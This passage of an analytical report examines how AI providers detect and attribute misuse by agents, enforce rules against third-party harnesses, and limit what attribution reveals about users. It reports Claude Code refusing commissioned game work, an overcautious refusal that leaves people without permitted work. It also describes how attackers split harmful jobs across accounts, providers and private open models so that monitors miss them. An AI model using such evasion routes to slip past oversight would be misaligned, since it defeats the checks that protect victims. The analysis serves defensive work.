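Ten days is quick for a human investigation of a complicated operation, but slow compared with the agents. In Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours on one stage of an intrusion and two to six hours on another. A detector that detects an operation only after days can limit the damage and help the victims, but it doesn't prevent the first intrusions.

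Anthropic didn't disclose when the operation started, how many accounts were involved, or exactly what led to its detection. Without a start date, outsiders can't tell how long it ran before anyone noticed. The report also contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses and file signatures, which other defenders could have looked for in their own systems. Publishing detection rules in full would help future attackers, but that is a weaker reason to withhold the addresses used in a finished operation.

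Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude. If some tasks went to other companies' models, its account of the operation is incomplete.

### Provider reports in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance and fraud. The people behind them range from suspected state-sponsored groups to politically motivated individuals. Except for one distillation case, all of the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its most capable ones.

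Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes similar reports in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), with editions on 8 September and 16 November. Both cover misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Google's Gemini. This wider scope is useful because a provider's own logs normally contain only its share of a job. Isak and Dressman also cite recent threat reports, one of them from OpenAI, in which people spread their work over several accounts, sessions or models.

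These reports show that providers find some split jobs. They show much less about how many providers miss, because companies can write only about the cases they detected and choose which of those to publish. Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found no public evaluation of the main AI companies' in-house monitoring systems, so the error rates in research papers come from other monitors, mostly on simulated traffic.

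### Warnings between companies

Anthropic shared information with "industry partners" after the 2025 campaign and, where appropriate, after the cases in its 2026 report. It doesn't name most of the partners or say how quickly they received warnings and what they did with them. So public evidence shows that sharing happens, but not whether it stops jobs in progress.

The twenty-step example suggests how much sharing flags could help. Suppose four providers with equally good monitors each receive five steps. There is still a 64% chance that at least one of them raises a flag, but if each waits for two flags of its own, the chance that any of them acts is only 9%. If they pool their flags and act on any two, that chance rises to 26%, the same as for a single provider that sees the whole job. However, pooling also raises the share of harmless jobs they act on from 0.4% to 1.7%.

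To pool flags, the providers need to know which flags concern the same job. In the web shop, company C may know the gateway's account while another model company knows company A's. A hashed user identifier doesn't help if each company calculates it differently. Payment details and network addresses are imperfect substitutes. A common task reference, like those that delegation standards propose, would be better, but a person who wants to hide a job has no reason to attach one.

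Companies can share general patterns more easily than customers' identities. If one company warns others that a certain combination of tools and instructions has appeared in several intrusions, each can search its own records without anyone handing over customers' conversations. Such a warning is also less dangerous if it is wrong. If companies shared names and blocked everyone on the list, one provider's false positive could shut an honest customer out of several services, and the other providers would lack the evidence to correct it.

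Indicators that companies share after a ten-day investigation can expose other parts of the same operation or help prevent the next one, but they arrive too late to stop a job that lasts a few hours. To stop such a job, companies would have to exchange indicators automatically, which would mean passing on flags that no person had reviewed.

### Models that nobody else can monitor

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own hardware, where no provider sees the requests. In the four-provider example, a provider monitored every step. If the customer instead runs fifteen of the twenty steps privately and sends five to a hosted model, the chance that any step is flagged falls to 23%, and sharing warnings doesn't raise it.

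The private model can also direct the hosted one. In the 2026 tests by Brown and colleagues, an open model working alone solved none of a set of difficult security exercises. When it directed a stronger hosted model, it solved 37% to 40% of them. The hosted model did the parts that needed its greater ability, but its provider never saw the overall goal. Isak and Dressman sent all the parts of each job to one family of models. They expect that sending each part to whichever company's model was least likely to refuse it would succeed more often, but they didn't test this.

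The provider of a hosted model still has some influence, because it controls the steps that a private model can't manage. But there may be few of these steps, and they may not be the suspicious ones. There will be fewer as open models improve, and if a job needs no hosted model, model providers have nothing to detect.

Whoever controls the affected system can still see the actions. If the web shop's hosting service knows which changes the owner approved, it can detect a forbidden one even when the instructions came from a model running on someone's own computer.

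## Choosing a response and correcting mistakes

A provider that suspects a violation usually has to respond before it can be certain. It may be wrong about which software is calling, who is behind the account or what the job is for. The right response therefore depends on how strong the evidence is and how much a mistake would hurt an honest customer.

### From a notice to a lawsuit

| Response | Evidence that can justify it | What a mistake costs an honest customer |
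|---|---|---|
| Notice or question | One credible signal, such as a fingerprint match | A few minutes and some worry |
| Rate limit | Unusual volume that persists | Delay, perhaps a missed deadline |
| Different price | Good evidence of which software made each charged request | Money, and the work of finding the cause |
| Refusal of a function | Signs that this particular task is forbidden | One task, or a whole line of work if the rule is broad |
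| Block on a program | Reliable identification, and a rule that users could have read beforehand | Broken tools for everyone who relies on it |
| Suspension of an account | Several independent signs that a person has reviewed | All access, sometimes for a whole organisation |
| Legal action | Records that would persuade a court | Legal fees, and pressure to give in without being at fault |

How much certainty a response needs can be put in a simple formula. Let *q* be the chance that a flagged customer broke the rule, *b* the harm that the response prevents if they did, and *m* the harm it does if they didn't. On average, the response does more good than harm if *q* is greater than *m*/(*m* + *b*). With some invented figures:

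| Response | *b* | *m* | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about a pricing rule | $10 | $1 | 9% |
| Higher charge | $50 | $150 | 75% |
| Suspension over price | $50 | $1,000 | 95% |
| Suspension over an attack in progress | $100,000 | $1,000 | 1% |

In the earlier example of a million sessions, only about a third of the flagged sessions broke a rule if half of the outer agents were permitted. That is enough for a notice but far too little for an automatic charge. In the last row, a provider that suspended accounts at 1% certainty would suspend 99 innocent customers for each attacker, so it should look for ways to reduce *m*, such as pausing only the dangerous function or having a person review the case within the hour.

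Refusing one function is often a good compromise because the customer keeps the rest of the service, but a broad refusal can stop legitimate work. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, Constantin (2026) reports developers' complaints that the tool also blocked commissioned work and allowed no exemption. The model can't check who owns a game, so a contractor working for the owner may look like someone copying it. Verified-access tiers could help if the owner is willing to go through the checks.

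### The dispute over third-party harnesses

Anthropic used most of these responses in 2026 against harnesses that ran on its customers' Claude subscriptions. At about 02:20 UTC on 9 January, subscription logins stopped working in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and in several similar tools. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's history of the dispute, Anthropic gave no advance notice. Users saw an error saying their credential was "only authorized for use with Claude Code".

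VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some accounts automatically, which Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team acknowledged was a mistake. Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew this fault had caused by 10 January, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

Shihipar said the harnesses had posed as Claude Code and produced unusual traffic without telemetry, the usage and error data that the official program sends to Anthropic. This made it hard for the company to diagnose faults, set rate limits and help customers, who often blamed the model when a harness failed.

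Many developers thought the real reason was cost. One estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, while the top Max plan cost $200. But that estimate is for Anthropic's own program, so it shows only that subscriptions were cheap and doesn't show that other harnesses cost more. Mark Jaquith, a developer, objected that subscribers had the same usage limits whichever client they used. The likely answer is that a flat price works only if most customers stay well below their limits, which an agent running all night doesn't do.

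David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the Ruby on Rails web framework, called the block "very customer hostile". Another developer thought it was gentle, since Anthropic could have closed accounts or charged people retroactively. Critics had a stronger complaint about timing, because Anthropic's consumer terms did not explicitly limit subscription logins to its own products until mid-February, about six weeks after the block. Shihipar maintained that the harnesses already violated the terms, but he planned to make the policy clearer on the sign-in screen.

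On 19 March, OpenCode removed its Claude sign-in and its other references to Anthropic after the company made legal demands. The description of the change, reproduced in FeedBagel's *GitHub Pull Request*, gives only "per legal requests" as the reason. Eighteen developers voted for the change and 540 voted against it. *Why Anthropic Sent a Legal Request to OpenCode*, a post from the makers of a rival agent, reports that other people's copies of the project restored the connection within a day. Anthropic still had to rely on checks on its own servers, because a legal demand can bind the maintainers of one project but anyone may publish a copy of open-source code.

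VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) gives a more technical reason for the separate charge that began on 4 April. Anthropic's own programs arrange their prompts so that its servers can reuse text they have already processed, which saves a lot of computing because coding agents keep resending the same conversation. Many outside harnesses did this badly, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, called them "really hard for us to do sustainably". Subscribers also got a one-time credit, which was worth one month's subscription according to *Anthropic Now Counts Third-Party Claude Harnesses Against Your Usage* (2026), but $100 for Pro and $200 for Max according to the developer's history.

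Charging a separate price is milder than blocking because work can continue. But it still depends on recognising the harness, and a detector's mistake soon led to the HERMES.md charges.

On 13 May, Anthropic announced a different scheme, due to start on 15 June. Each subscriber would get a monthly credit for automated use, worth $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. Anthropic would deduct usage at API prices, and unused credit would expire at the end of the month. The scheme also covered Claude Code when it ran without a person present, so it came closer to charging for automation than for using a competitor's software. But it could also apply to use that wasn't automated. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, told its users that running Claude Code through Zed would draw on the new credit, even if a person typed every instruction.

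Theo Browne, a developer and YouTuber, estimated that people who used such tools would get 25 times less usage for their money. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that some replies called the announcement "gaslighting" and that OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use.

Anthropic withdrew the scheme on the day it was due to start, before it took effect. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* reports that the company gave no date for a revised plan.

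As of December 2026, two Anthropic pages cover the use of Claude subscriptions through automated and third-party software, and they are not easy to reconcile. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), automated Claude Code sessions, programs built with the company's agent toolkit and third-party apps all draw on ordinary subscription limits. Since 7 October, Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included monthly API credits. But Anthropic still bans Claude logins in outside developers' applications, and it forbids those developers to collect users' session tokens. The clearest permitted case is a user who signs in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even on someone else's platform.

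Harnesses that use a Claude login directly may be a separate case. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) described signing in through Pi, an independent coding agent, which displayed a warning that Anthropic would bill the usage by the token. Anthropic then charged the blogger that way, despite the help page's statement about third-party apps. A customer could easily break a rule here by accident, which is a good reason to send a notice first.

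OpenAI made the opposite choice. Within days of the January block, it helped OpenCode let ChatGPT subscribers use their plans in the tool, and it later made similar arrangements with OpenHands and RooCode. OpenAI benefited by winning customers from a competitor. The arrangements probably also help with attribution, because developers have no reason to disguise a harness as Codex once OpenAI has allowed it. But OpenAI faces the same costs from agents that run all night, and Axios expects every provider to move away from unlimited use eventually.

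### Prices and safety rules

Throughout the dispute, developers could use the same harnesses with the same Claude models if they paid for an API key. Paying API prices instead of using a $200 subscription would not make a dangerous harness safer, so the restriction concerned price and support more than safety.

The distinction affects how quickly a provider needs to act. When a customer breaks a pricing rule, the provider loses money that it can measure and perhaps recover, and waiting a month adds another month of underpriced use. The developer who wrote the history of the dispute argues that Anthropic should have given at least 30 days' notice of the January block, along with instructions for switching, and the pricing problem doesn't seem to have ruled that out. But if someone is using an agent to break into a hospital's computers, even a brief warning could help the attacker.

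The mistaken bans in January probably happened because Anthropic used some of the same systems to enforce its pricing rules and its abuse rules. The block on harnesses was meant to return an error message, but the traffic also triggered abuse filters, which closed accounts. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping suspected pricing violations out of the systems that ban accounts.

Rules against helping competitors are harder to classify. A provider may present distillation as a security problem, and sometimes it is one, but the provider also has a commercial interest in stopping it. When the provider gives its reason for a suspension, it should say which interest it is protecting, since customers and courts may accept a suspension for one but not the other.

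### Enforcing a rule through Cursor

In the same week as the January block, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to Claude in Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers. VentureBeat's sources describe this as a separate action under the ban on competing products in Anthropic's commercial terms. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that Cursor had said Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* quotes his message, in which he expected "a hit on productivity" but thought losing access would push xAI to develop its own coding products.

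Anthropic enforced its rule through Cursor. xAI's engineers used Claude as Cursor's customers, so Anthropic's own records might have contained little more than Cursor's account. Cursor knew who its customers were, and one company could lose access to Claude while other customers kept it. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor has explained publicly how they identified the xAI users. The case still shows that a provider can enforce a rule against an end user it has no contract with, if the intermediary knows the user and cooperates.

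Providers have also cut off the intermediaries themselves. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, another coding tool. OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy Windsurf at the time. Windsurf had to remove direct access to Claude for its free users, and paying users waited weeks for Anthropic to restore theirs.

OpenAI gave much more warning when it decided to stop supplying Cursor after SpaceX, which now includes xAI, bought the company. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August 2026, proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days later, which OpenAI called the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that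 xAI violated those terms.

This is evidence about the new owner's past conduct, not about a violation by Cursor's users. OpenAI didn't need such evidence, because its contract let it cancel after a change of ownership. But OpenAI acknowledged that the developers who relied on its models in Cursor would suffer most. Those developers had alternatives. Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor despite its earlier action against xAI, according to The State of AI (2026).

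Acting against an intermediary stops many violations at once but harms many people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a gateway has 10,000 customers and 20 of them break the rules. If the provider closes the gateway's account, it stops all 20 but also cuts off 9,980 others. If the gateway instead suspends customers individually and catches all 20, only 20 innocent customers lose access, even if half of its suspensions are mistakes.

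The second approach requires a gateway that can identify its customers and is willing to lose the income from some of them. A provider can test this by sending the gateway the identifiers of suspicious requests and a deadline for dealing with them. If the gateway doesn't act, the provider can slow traffic that lacks end-user identifiers before closing the account. There is less reason for these gradual steps when a reseller's traffic is mostly forbidden, because closing its account harms few legitimate customers. A serious attack in progress may also leave no time to exchange messages.

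In the web shop, closing the gateway's account could interrupt the coding agent halfway through its changes and leave the checkout page worse than before. Company C could limit the damage by letting jobs in progress finish unless the jobs themselves were dangerous.

### Notice, review and appeal

A useful notice tells the customer which rule they appear to have broken, when, and through which account or program. It can leave out details that would help someone evade the detector. The January error message partly met this standard because users learned that the login was the problem, but the developer with the HERMES.md commit received no such message.

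An error message sent to an agent may never reach a person. The outer agent might try again or give the job to another model. The provider should therefore also write to the account holder, and an intermediary should pass the notice on to the customer it concerns.

The provider also needs to keep the evidence behind its decision: the requests that triggered the detector, the detector's version, and the scores. If it keeps only the verdict, a reviewer can do little more than run a newer detector on different traffic. A person should examine this evidence before any suspension. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the review should follow within hours, and the reviewer should be able to reverse the suspension.

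Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes a process with some of these features. A banned user can log in to file an appeal, which the Safeguards team can investigate. Banned users can usually export their data too. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review even if their own accounts are in good standing. Warnings to API customers depend on the level of violations across the whole account, so a customer may have to work out which of its users committed the violations. In November the page warned of slower replies than usual.

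If company C were Anthropic, the web shop's owner couldn't use this process, because the appeal form requires a login and the owner has no account. The owner would have to complain to company A, which would have to persuade the gateway to appeal. This route would be shorter if affected end users could submit evidence through the intermediary, perhaps using the identifier attached to the blocked request.

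Publicity can work as an unofficial appeal, but it isn't a fair one, because most banned users can't count on a competitor's executive to take up their case. 冬梅 (2026) reports in *AI圈上演神级互撕！Codex、Claude Code两位负责人公开对喷* that Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, encouraged developers in July to run an OpenAI model inside Claude Code. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes such arrangements as a way to save money. Alex Getman used one, and in August Anthropic suddenly banned Getman's account. The sequence suggests a connection but doesn't establish why Anthropic imposed the ban. Sottiaux questioned the ban in public, and Cherny personally replied.

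After an appeal succeeds, the provider should restore access, refund any charges and remove the violation from the customer's record, so that it doesn't count towards a later ban. It should also look for other customers affected by the same fault. Anthropic partly did this when it reversed all the known January bans, but a company that learns of mistakes mainly through complaints will miss people who gave up or never noticed.

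### Counting the mistakes

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals twice a year. The latest, from Anthropic (2026), are much larger than those in earlier editions.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

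The 2024 row comes from Anthropic (2025), and the 2025 appeals come from a later Anthropic edition. The number of bans for that period comes from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that collects official figures. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025.

Anthropic issued almost eight times as many bans in early 2026 as in the previous half-year, and appeals succeeded about three times as often. The higher success rate may be because Anthropic's detectors made more mistakes or because its reviewers became more generous, but the totals don't show which.

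The 42,000 overturned bans are only 0.4% of all bans, but that isn't the error rate, because most banned users never appealed. Some were probably fraudulent account holders who opened another account, while others may have been innocent and given up. If reviewers judged every appeal correctly, and people who appealed were at least as likely to be innocent as those who didn't, the number of mistaken bans would be between 42,000 and about 1.2 million. Anthropic could narrow that range by having people review a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

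A breakdown by reason would also help, because the totals combine violations of the usage policy, the terms of service and the regional rules. Outsiders can't tell how many bans concerned third-party harnesses or how often those bans were wrong. The totals also leave out mistaken charges and rate limits, which can affect customers who keep their accounts. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) contains more detail on content moderation, but only for the parts of Claude.ai that the European law covers.

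Comparison with other providers is difficult. The threat reports from OpenAI and Google describe selected cases of misuse, which can't replace counts of wrongful bans and successful appeals. No AI Lockout cautions that even the official figures it collects from different platforms are not always directly comparable. A common format would need to include at least the number of each type of response, the rule involved, the number of appeals and reversals, and how long customers waited for a decision.

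## Limiting what attribution reveals about users

Companies have to collect information about an agent's users to attribute its actions, and most of those users have broken no rules. The records used to identify a reseller or support an appeal can also reveal an ordinary customer's employer, location or plans, sometimes to companies the customer has never heard of.

### What the records disclose

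An email address identifies a person and often their employer. Less obvious identifiers can reveal similar information. The web address of a company's gateway often contains the company's name, a time zone gives a rough location, and the tool definitions in a prompt show which software someone works with.

Delegated instructions may reveal the most about users. Flanagan compares someone who visits several airline websites with someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The browsing history shows an interest in flying, but the instruction also reveals the person's medical condition, budget and job search. The airline needs very little of this information, but it could receive all of it if a delegation standard passes the person's intent from agent to agent.

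Anyone who reads the assistant's instruction to the coding agent learns that the web shop can't take payments, which a competitor or a lender might want to know.

Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because a few ordinary traits can single someone out. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users. One in 20 is in a certain time zone, one in 50 uses a certain harness, and one in 500 connects through a certain company's gateway. If the traits are independent, the expected number of users with all three is

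1,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/500 = 2.

A fourth trait that half of all users share, such as an operating system, would leave one person on average.

Real traits overlap, so they narrow the group more slowly. If everyone who uses the gateway is also in that time zone, the time zone adds nothing, and about 40 people remain. But a provider usually has many more than four traits, and it only needs to link a profile to a name once to identify the person's other requests.

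### The marker in Claude Code's date line

Claude Code includes a short sentence giving the date in its model's prompt. For about three months in 2026, it also used that sentence's punctuation to send Anthropic information about the user's setup.

The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* dates the code to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. It ran only if the user had set a custom server address, as people do to connect through a gateway. The program then checked whether the address was on a hidden list of domains, whether it contained a keyword associated with a Chinese AI company, and whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. It recorded the first two results by choosing among four nearly identical apostrophes, and the third by writing the date with either hyphens or slashes.

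The sentence can use any of four apostrophe characters and either of two date formats, which gives eight versions, enough to encode three yes-or-no answers. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 domains on the list. They included large Chinese companies and services that appeared to resell access to Claude. Anthropic had lightly scrambled the list so that a simple text search would not find it.

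The Reddit user LegitMichel777 exposed the feature at the end of June. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) published a readable version of the code on 30 June, and Schmalbach confirmed that the previous release had written a plain date. Schmalbach also corrected some alarmed early claims, reporting that the code did not look up the user's IP address or search for a VPN, and that Anthropic would receive the marker only if the gateway forwarded the prompt intact. The gateway could read the marker too. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so the analysis shows what the program wrote but not what reached Anthropic.

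Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team responded that day, calling the marker "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger measures, had been meaning to remove the marker for a while, and would remove it in the next day's release. By 7 July, Anthropic had removed the code but had not published a detailed account of the episode, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026).

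Without such an account, outsiders don't know how many customers the program marked or whether the marker led to any bans. A column on the Chinese technology site Huxiu describes a wave of bans on users in China during the same days, including a ban on one of the columnist's two Max accounts. The timing suggests the marker may have contributed, but Anthropic was also using several other methods to find such accounts.

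Alibaba reacted within days. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026), published in a newspaper that Alibaba owns, reports that an internal notice of 2 July cited "back-door risks" and banned staff from using Claude Code in the office from 10 July. *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that Alibaba told employees to use its own coding platform, Qoder. Alibaba also had another reason to drop the tool, because Anthropic had accused it of a huge distillation campaign the month before.

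The main objection was to the secrecy of the check, which the release notes didn't mention. LegitMichel777 called the feature "a fundamental violation of user trust" and pointed out that Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands. Thereallo argued that hiding a signal in the prompt makes Anthropic's other privacy claims harder to believe, and that a documented field could have carried the same information. Both thought determined resellers could easily evade the check, so it would mostly catch developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups. For example, the keyword test could mark a researcher whose local test server had "deepseek" in its name.

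Anthropic also has a reasonable defence. Resellers and distillation were real problems, most users never triggered the check, and the marker contained no code or conversation. If Anthropic had published the list, resellers would have known which addresses to stop using. Schmalbach accepts that Anthropic may try to detect unauthorised resale, and prefers the term "covert route fingerprinting" to "spyware", which the Reddit post used.

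Anthropic had already conceded part of the argument in June, when it apologised for hiding safeguards in the Claude Fable 5 model and called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Anthropic explained that people can probe visible safeguards, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause few false positives. The date-line marker stayed in Claude Code for almost three weeks after the statement.

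The marker disclosed only three yes-or-no answers, which are far less identifying than the user's email address, which the same part of the prompt could contain in plain text. The secrecy probably did more damage than the data. Anthropic could have avoided much of that damage by disclosing that Claude Code checks custom addresses for signs of resale, without publishing the list.

### Ways to collect less

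Attribution combines three questions: which software sent a request, on whose authority, and on whose instructions. A provider rarely needs every detail to answer them. Under each way of limiting the data, the provider can still answer some of these questions, but some investigations become harder.

| Remedy | Question it can still answer | Investigation it prevents or hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed signals | Which software, and by what route | Catching resellers who adapt to the published check |
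| A separate identifier for each service | Whose authority, within one service | Connecting parts of a job at different services |
| Credentials that prove one fact | Whether the customer or agent has the required status or permission | Finding the same person's earlier requests |
| Anonymous rate-limit tokens | Whether a request falls within an authorised allowance | Tracing an abusive request to a customer |
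| Aggregate analysis | Which software and what kinds of instructions are common | Acting against a particular account |
| Short retention | All three, until the records expire | Reconstructing slow jobs and old disputes |
| Identity held by a third party | Whose authority, after a justified request | Searching through customers' identities without a stated reason |

Anthropic already publishes some of its signals. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 support machine-readable marks in what they generate. Anthropic also documents the session and agent identifiers in Claude Code's requests. A provider can disclose what it collects and why while keeping the exact detection rule private. Resellers will learn something from even a general description, but it will also help customers decide whether to trust the program.

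**Separate identifiers.** The plain hash that OpenAI recommends for usernames and email addresses gives limited protection, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match. If two companies use the same method, they can also match their records directly. A better method combines the user's identifier with a secret and the name of the receiving service before hashing. In the web shop, company A could give the gateway and the hosting service different codes for the owner, and neither service could calculate the other's code. OpenID Connect, a common standard for signing in, supports separate identifiers like these.

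But separate identifiers also prevent providers from matching their flags when they want to pool warnings about one job. Company A holds the secret needed to match the identifiers, so the providers could ask it to compare particular ones when they have good reason. That works only if Company A is honest and isn't under investigation itself.

An issuer can verify a person once, checking any identity documents, and sign a credential that lists facts about them. The person can later prove one of those facts, for example that they live in a supported region, without revealing the rest.

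In a simple version, the issuer combines each fact with a random value, hashes the two together and signs the list of hashes. The person reveals one fact with its random value, and the service checks that the resulting hash is on the signed list. But the list and signature are the same every time, so two services that compare records can recognise the person. More advanced credentials use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The person proves that they hold a valid signature without showing it, so two uses can't be matched through the credential.

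This privacy also makes credentials easier to share. If one person lends a credential to fifty strangers, the service may be unable to tell that the fifty valid proofs come from the same credential. The issuer can make lending harder by binding the credential to a key in the person's phone, but the person could still leave an agent running on that phone for others to use. A service that asks for a region, a profession and an employer may also still learn enough to identify the person, even if each proof reveals only one fact.

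**Anonymous rate-limit tokens.** Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, lets someone show that an issuer has approved them without showing who they are. In its publicly verifiable form, it works roughly like this:

1. The user's software satisfies an issuer's conditions, perhaps by signing in to a paid account.
2. It creates a random token and mathematically disguises it, and the issuer signs the disguised version.
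3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen.
4. A service checks the signature and records the token so that nobody can use it twice.

Even if the issuer and the service compare records, the token doesn't show which user received it. They might still identify the user from an IP address or the timing, especially if the issuer served only a few people that day.

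A basic token works only once, which is awkward for agents that make hundreds of calls. Proposals that Cloudflare described in 2025 would adapt the idea to agents. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, the software can use one credential up to a fixed number of times. Each use produces a tag from one of the permitted numbers. Going over the limit means reusing a number, which repeats a tag and reveals the excess, but uses within the limit can't be linked to each other. Anonymous Credit Tokens work like a prepaid balance. If the software has 100 credits and spends five, it gets a new token worth 95 that the issuer can't connect to the old one. A service could withhold the new token after a request that breaks its rules, which would stop further spending without identifying anyone.

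These tokens limit volume well only if it is hard to get more of them. If each account is allowed 100 requests a day, a reseller with 20,000 accounts can still make 2 million requests a day. The provider would also lose some of the evidence it now uses to connect those accounts, so it would have to check applicants more carefully.

**Aggregate analysis.** A provider can study its traffic without showing analysts individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size, because a group of two may describe an identifiable person.

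In a recent pilot, Anthropic ran such analyses for outside researchers, using conversations from April and May 2026. It analyzed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the plans beforehand, and the Claude Code sample included only conversations from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

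The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. This protects businesses, but it also leaves out traffic like the web shop's, which reaches the model's provider through an API account. A similar study of API traffic could estimate how common outer agents are and what people use them for, but a provider would have to go back to individual records to suspend an account.

An independent organisation could check customers' identities, give each customer a different pseudonym at each service, and reveal a name only for an agreed reason, such as a court order. The provider could still block a pseudonym immediately. If the organisation gave each person only one pseudonym per service, a banned customer couldn't simply return under another.

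If a separate organisation holds the records linking pseudonyms to names, a provider can block a user without learning who they are. In the 2025 espionage campaign, some stages of an intrusion took only hours, so a provider couldn't have waited days for a court to release a name. It could have blocked the pseudonyms first and asked for the names later. The organisation would be an attractive target for thieves and governments, but dividing the key to the records among three custodians and requiring two of them to cooperate would offer some protection. The records still wouldn't identify a customer who had paid someone else to pass the identity check.

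### Who needs to know what in the web shop

The owner's name, the shop's code and the permission to change files don't all have to be sent together. The table applies if the companies support delegation tokens and company A sends the gateway a separate pseudonym for each end user.

| Party | What it needs to know | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | What changed, what it cost, and which companies handled the shop's data | The wording of every intermediate prompt |
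| Company A (assistant) | The owner's account, the request and its limits | The owner's password at the hosting service |
| Company B (coding agent) | That a licensed customer is running a permitted copy | The owner's name and, if the program runs elsewhere, the shop's code |
| Gateway | A's account, a pseudonym for the end user, and the usage to bill | The owner's name and unrelated conversations |
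| Company C (model) | The gateway's account, the pseudonym, the harness, and the text needed to answer and check for misuse | The owner's name and payment details |
| Hosting service | The owner's account, the acting agent, the permitted change and its expiry time | The prompts, the model and the reason for the repair |

If company C detects a violation, it can ask the gateway to block the pseudonym. The gateway passes the request to company A, which can identify the owner if an investigation requires it. Only company A needs a list that connects the pseudonym to a name.

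The text sent to C can still identify the user. The checkout page may contain the shop's name, address and phone number, so C could identify the business from the first file it receives. Company A could replace those details before sending the code, but it might break the page or miss a name in a comment. Most of the other remedies have the same limitation. An anonymous token hides who sent a request, but it doesn't help much if the text of the request identifies the sender.

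The separation also depends on the assistant, the gateway and the model coming from different companies. If one company supplied all three, it could combine three rows of the table in its own database. Contracts and internal access rules could restrict that, but an outsider would struggle to check whether the company followed them.

### Zero retention and monitoring over time

Under a zero data retention agreement, a provider doesn't store a business customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Companies with confidential data want this because a provider can't leak records it didn't keep. But zero retention conflicts with monitoring across sessions, which depends on stored records.

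Return to the harmful job with twenty steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being flagged, and suppose the provider acts after two flags. If the steps arrive one week apart, the result depends on how long the provider remembers them:

| What the provider keeps | Chance of acting on the job |
|---|---|
| All flags until the job ends | 26% |
| Flags from the past 30 days | 13% |
| Nothing between steps | 0% |

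With 30 days of records, the provider never holds more than five of the steps at once. It could get back to 26% by deleting the text promptly and keeping only the flags for longer. That would reveal much less about the customer but would also remove the evidence a reviewer needs if the customer appeals.

In June 2026, Anthropic decided to store prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days, then delete them automatically unless they were needed for safety investigations or legal requirements. Zero retention was unavailable in any workspace or Enterprise organisation with access to those models, and on other companies' platforms that offered them. Customers who already qualified for zero retention could keep it by using older Claude models.

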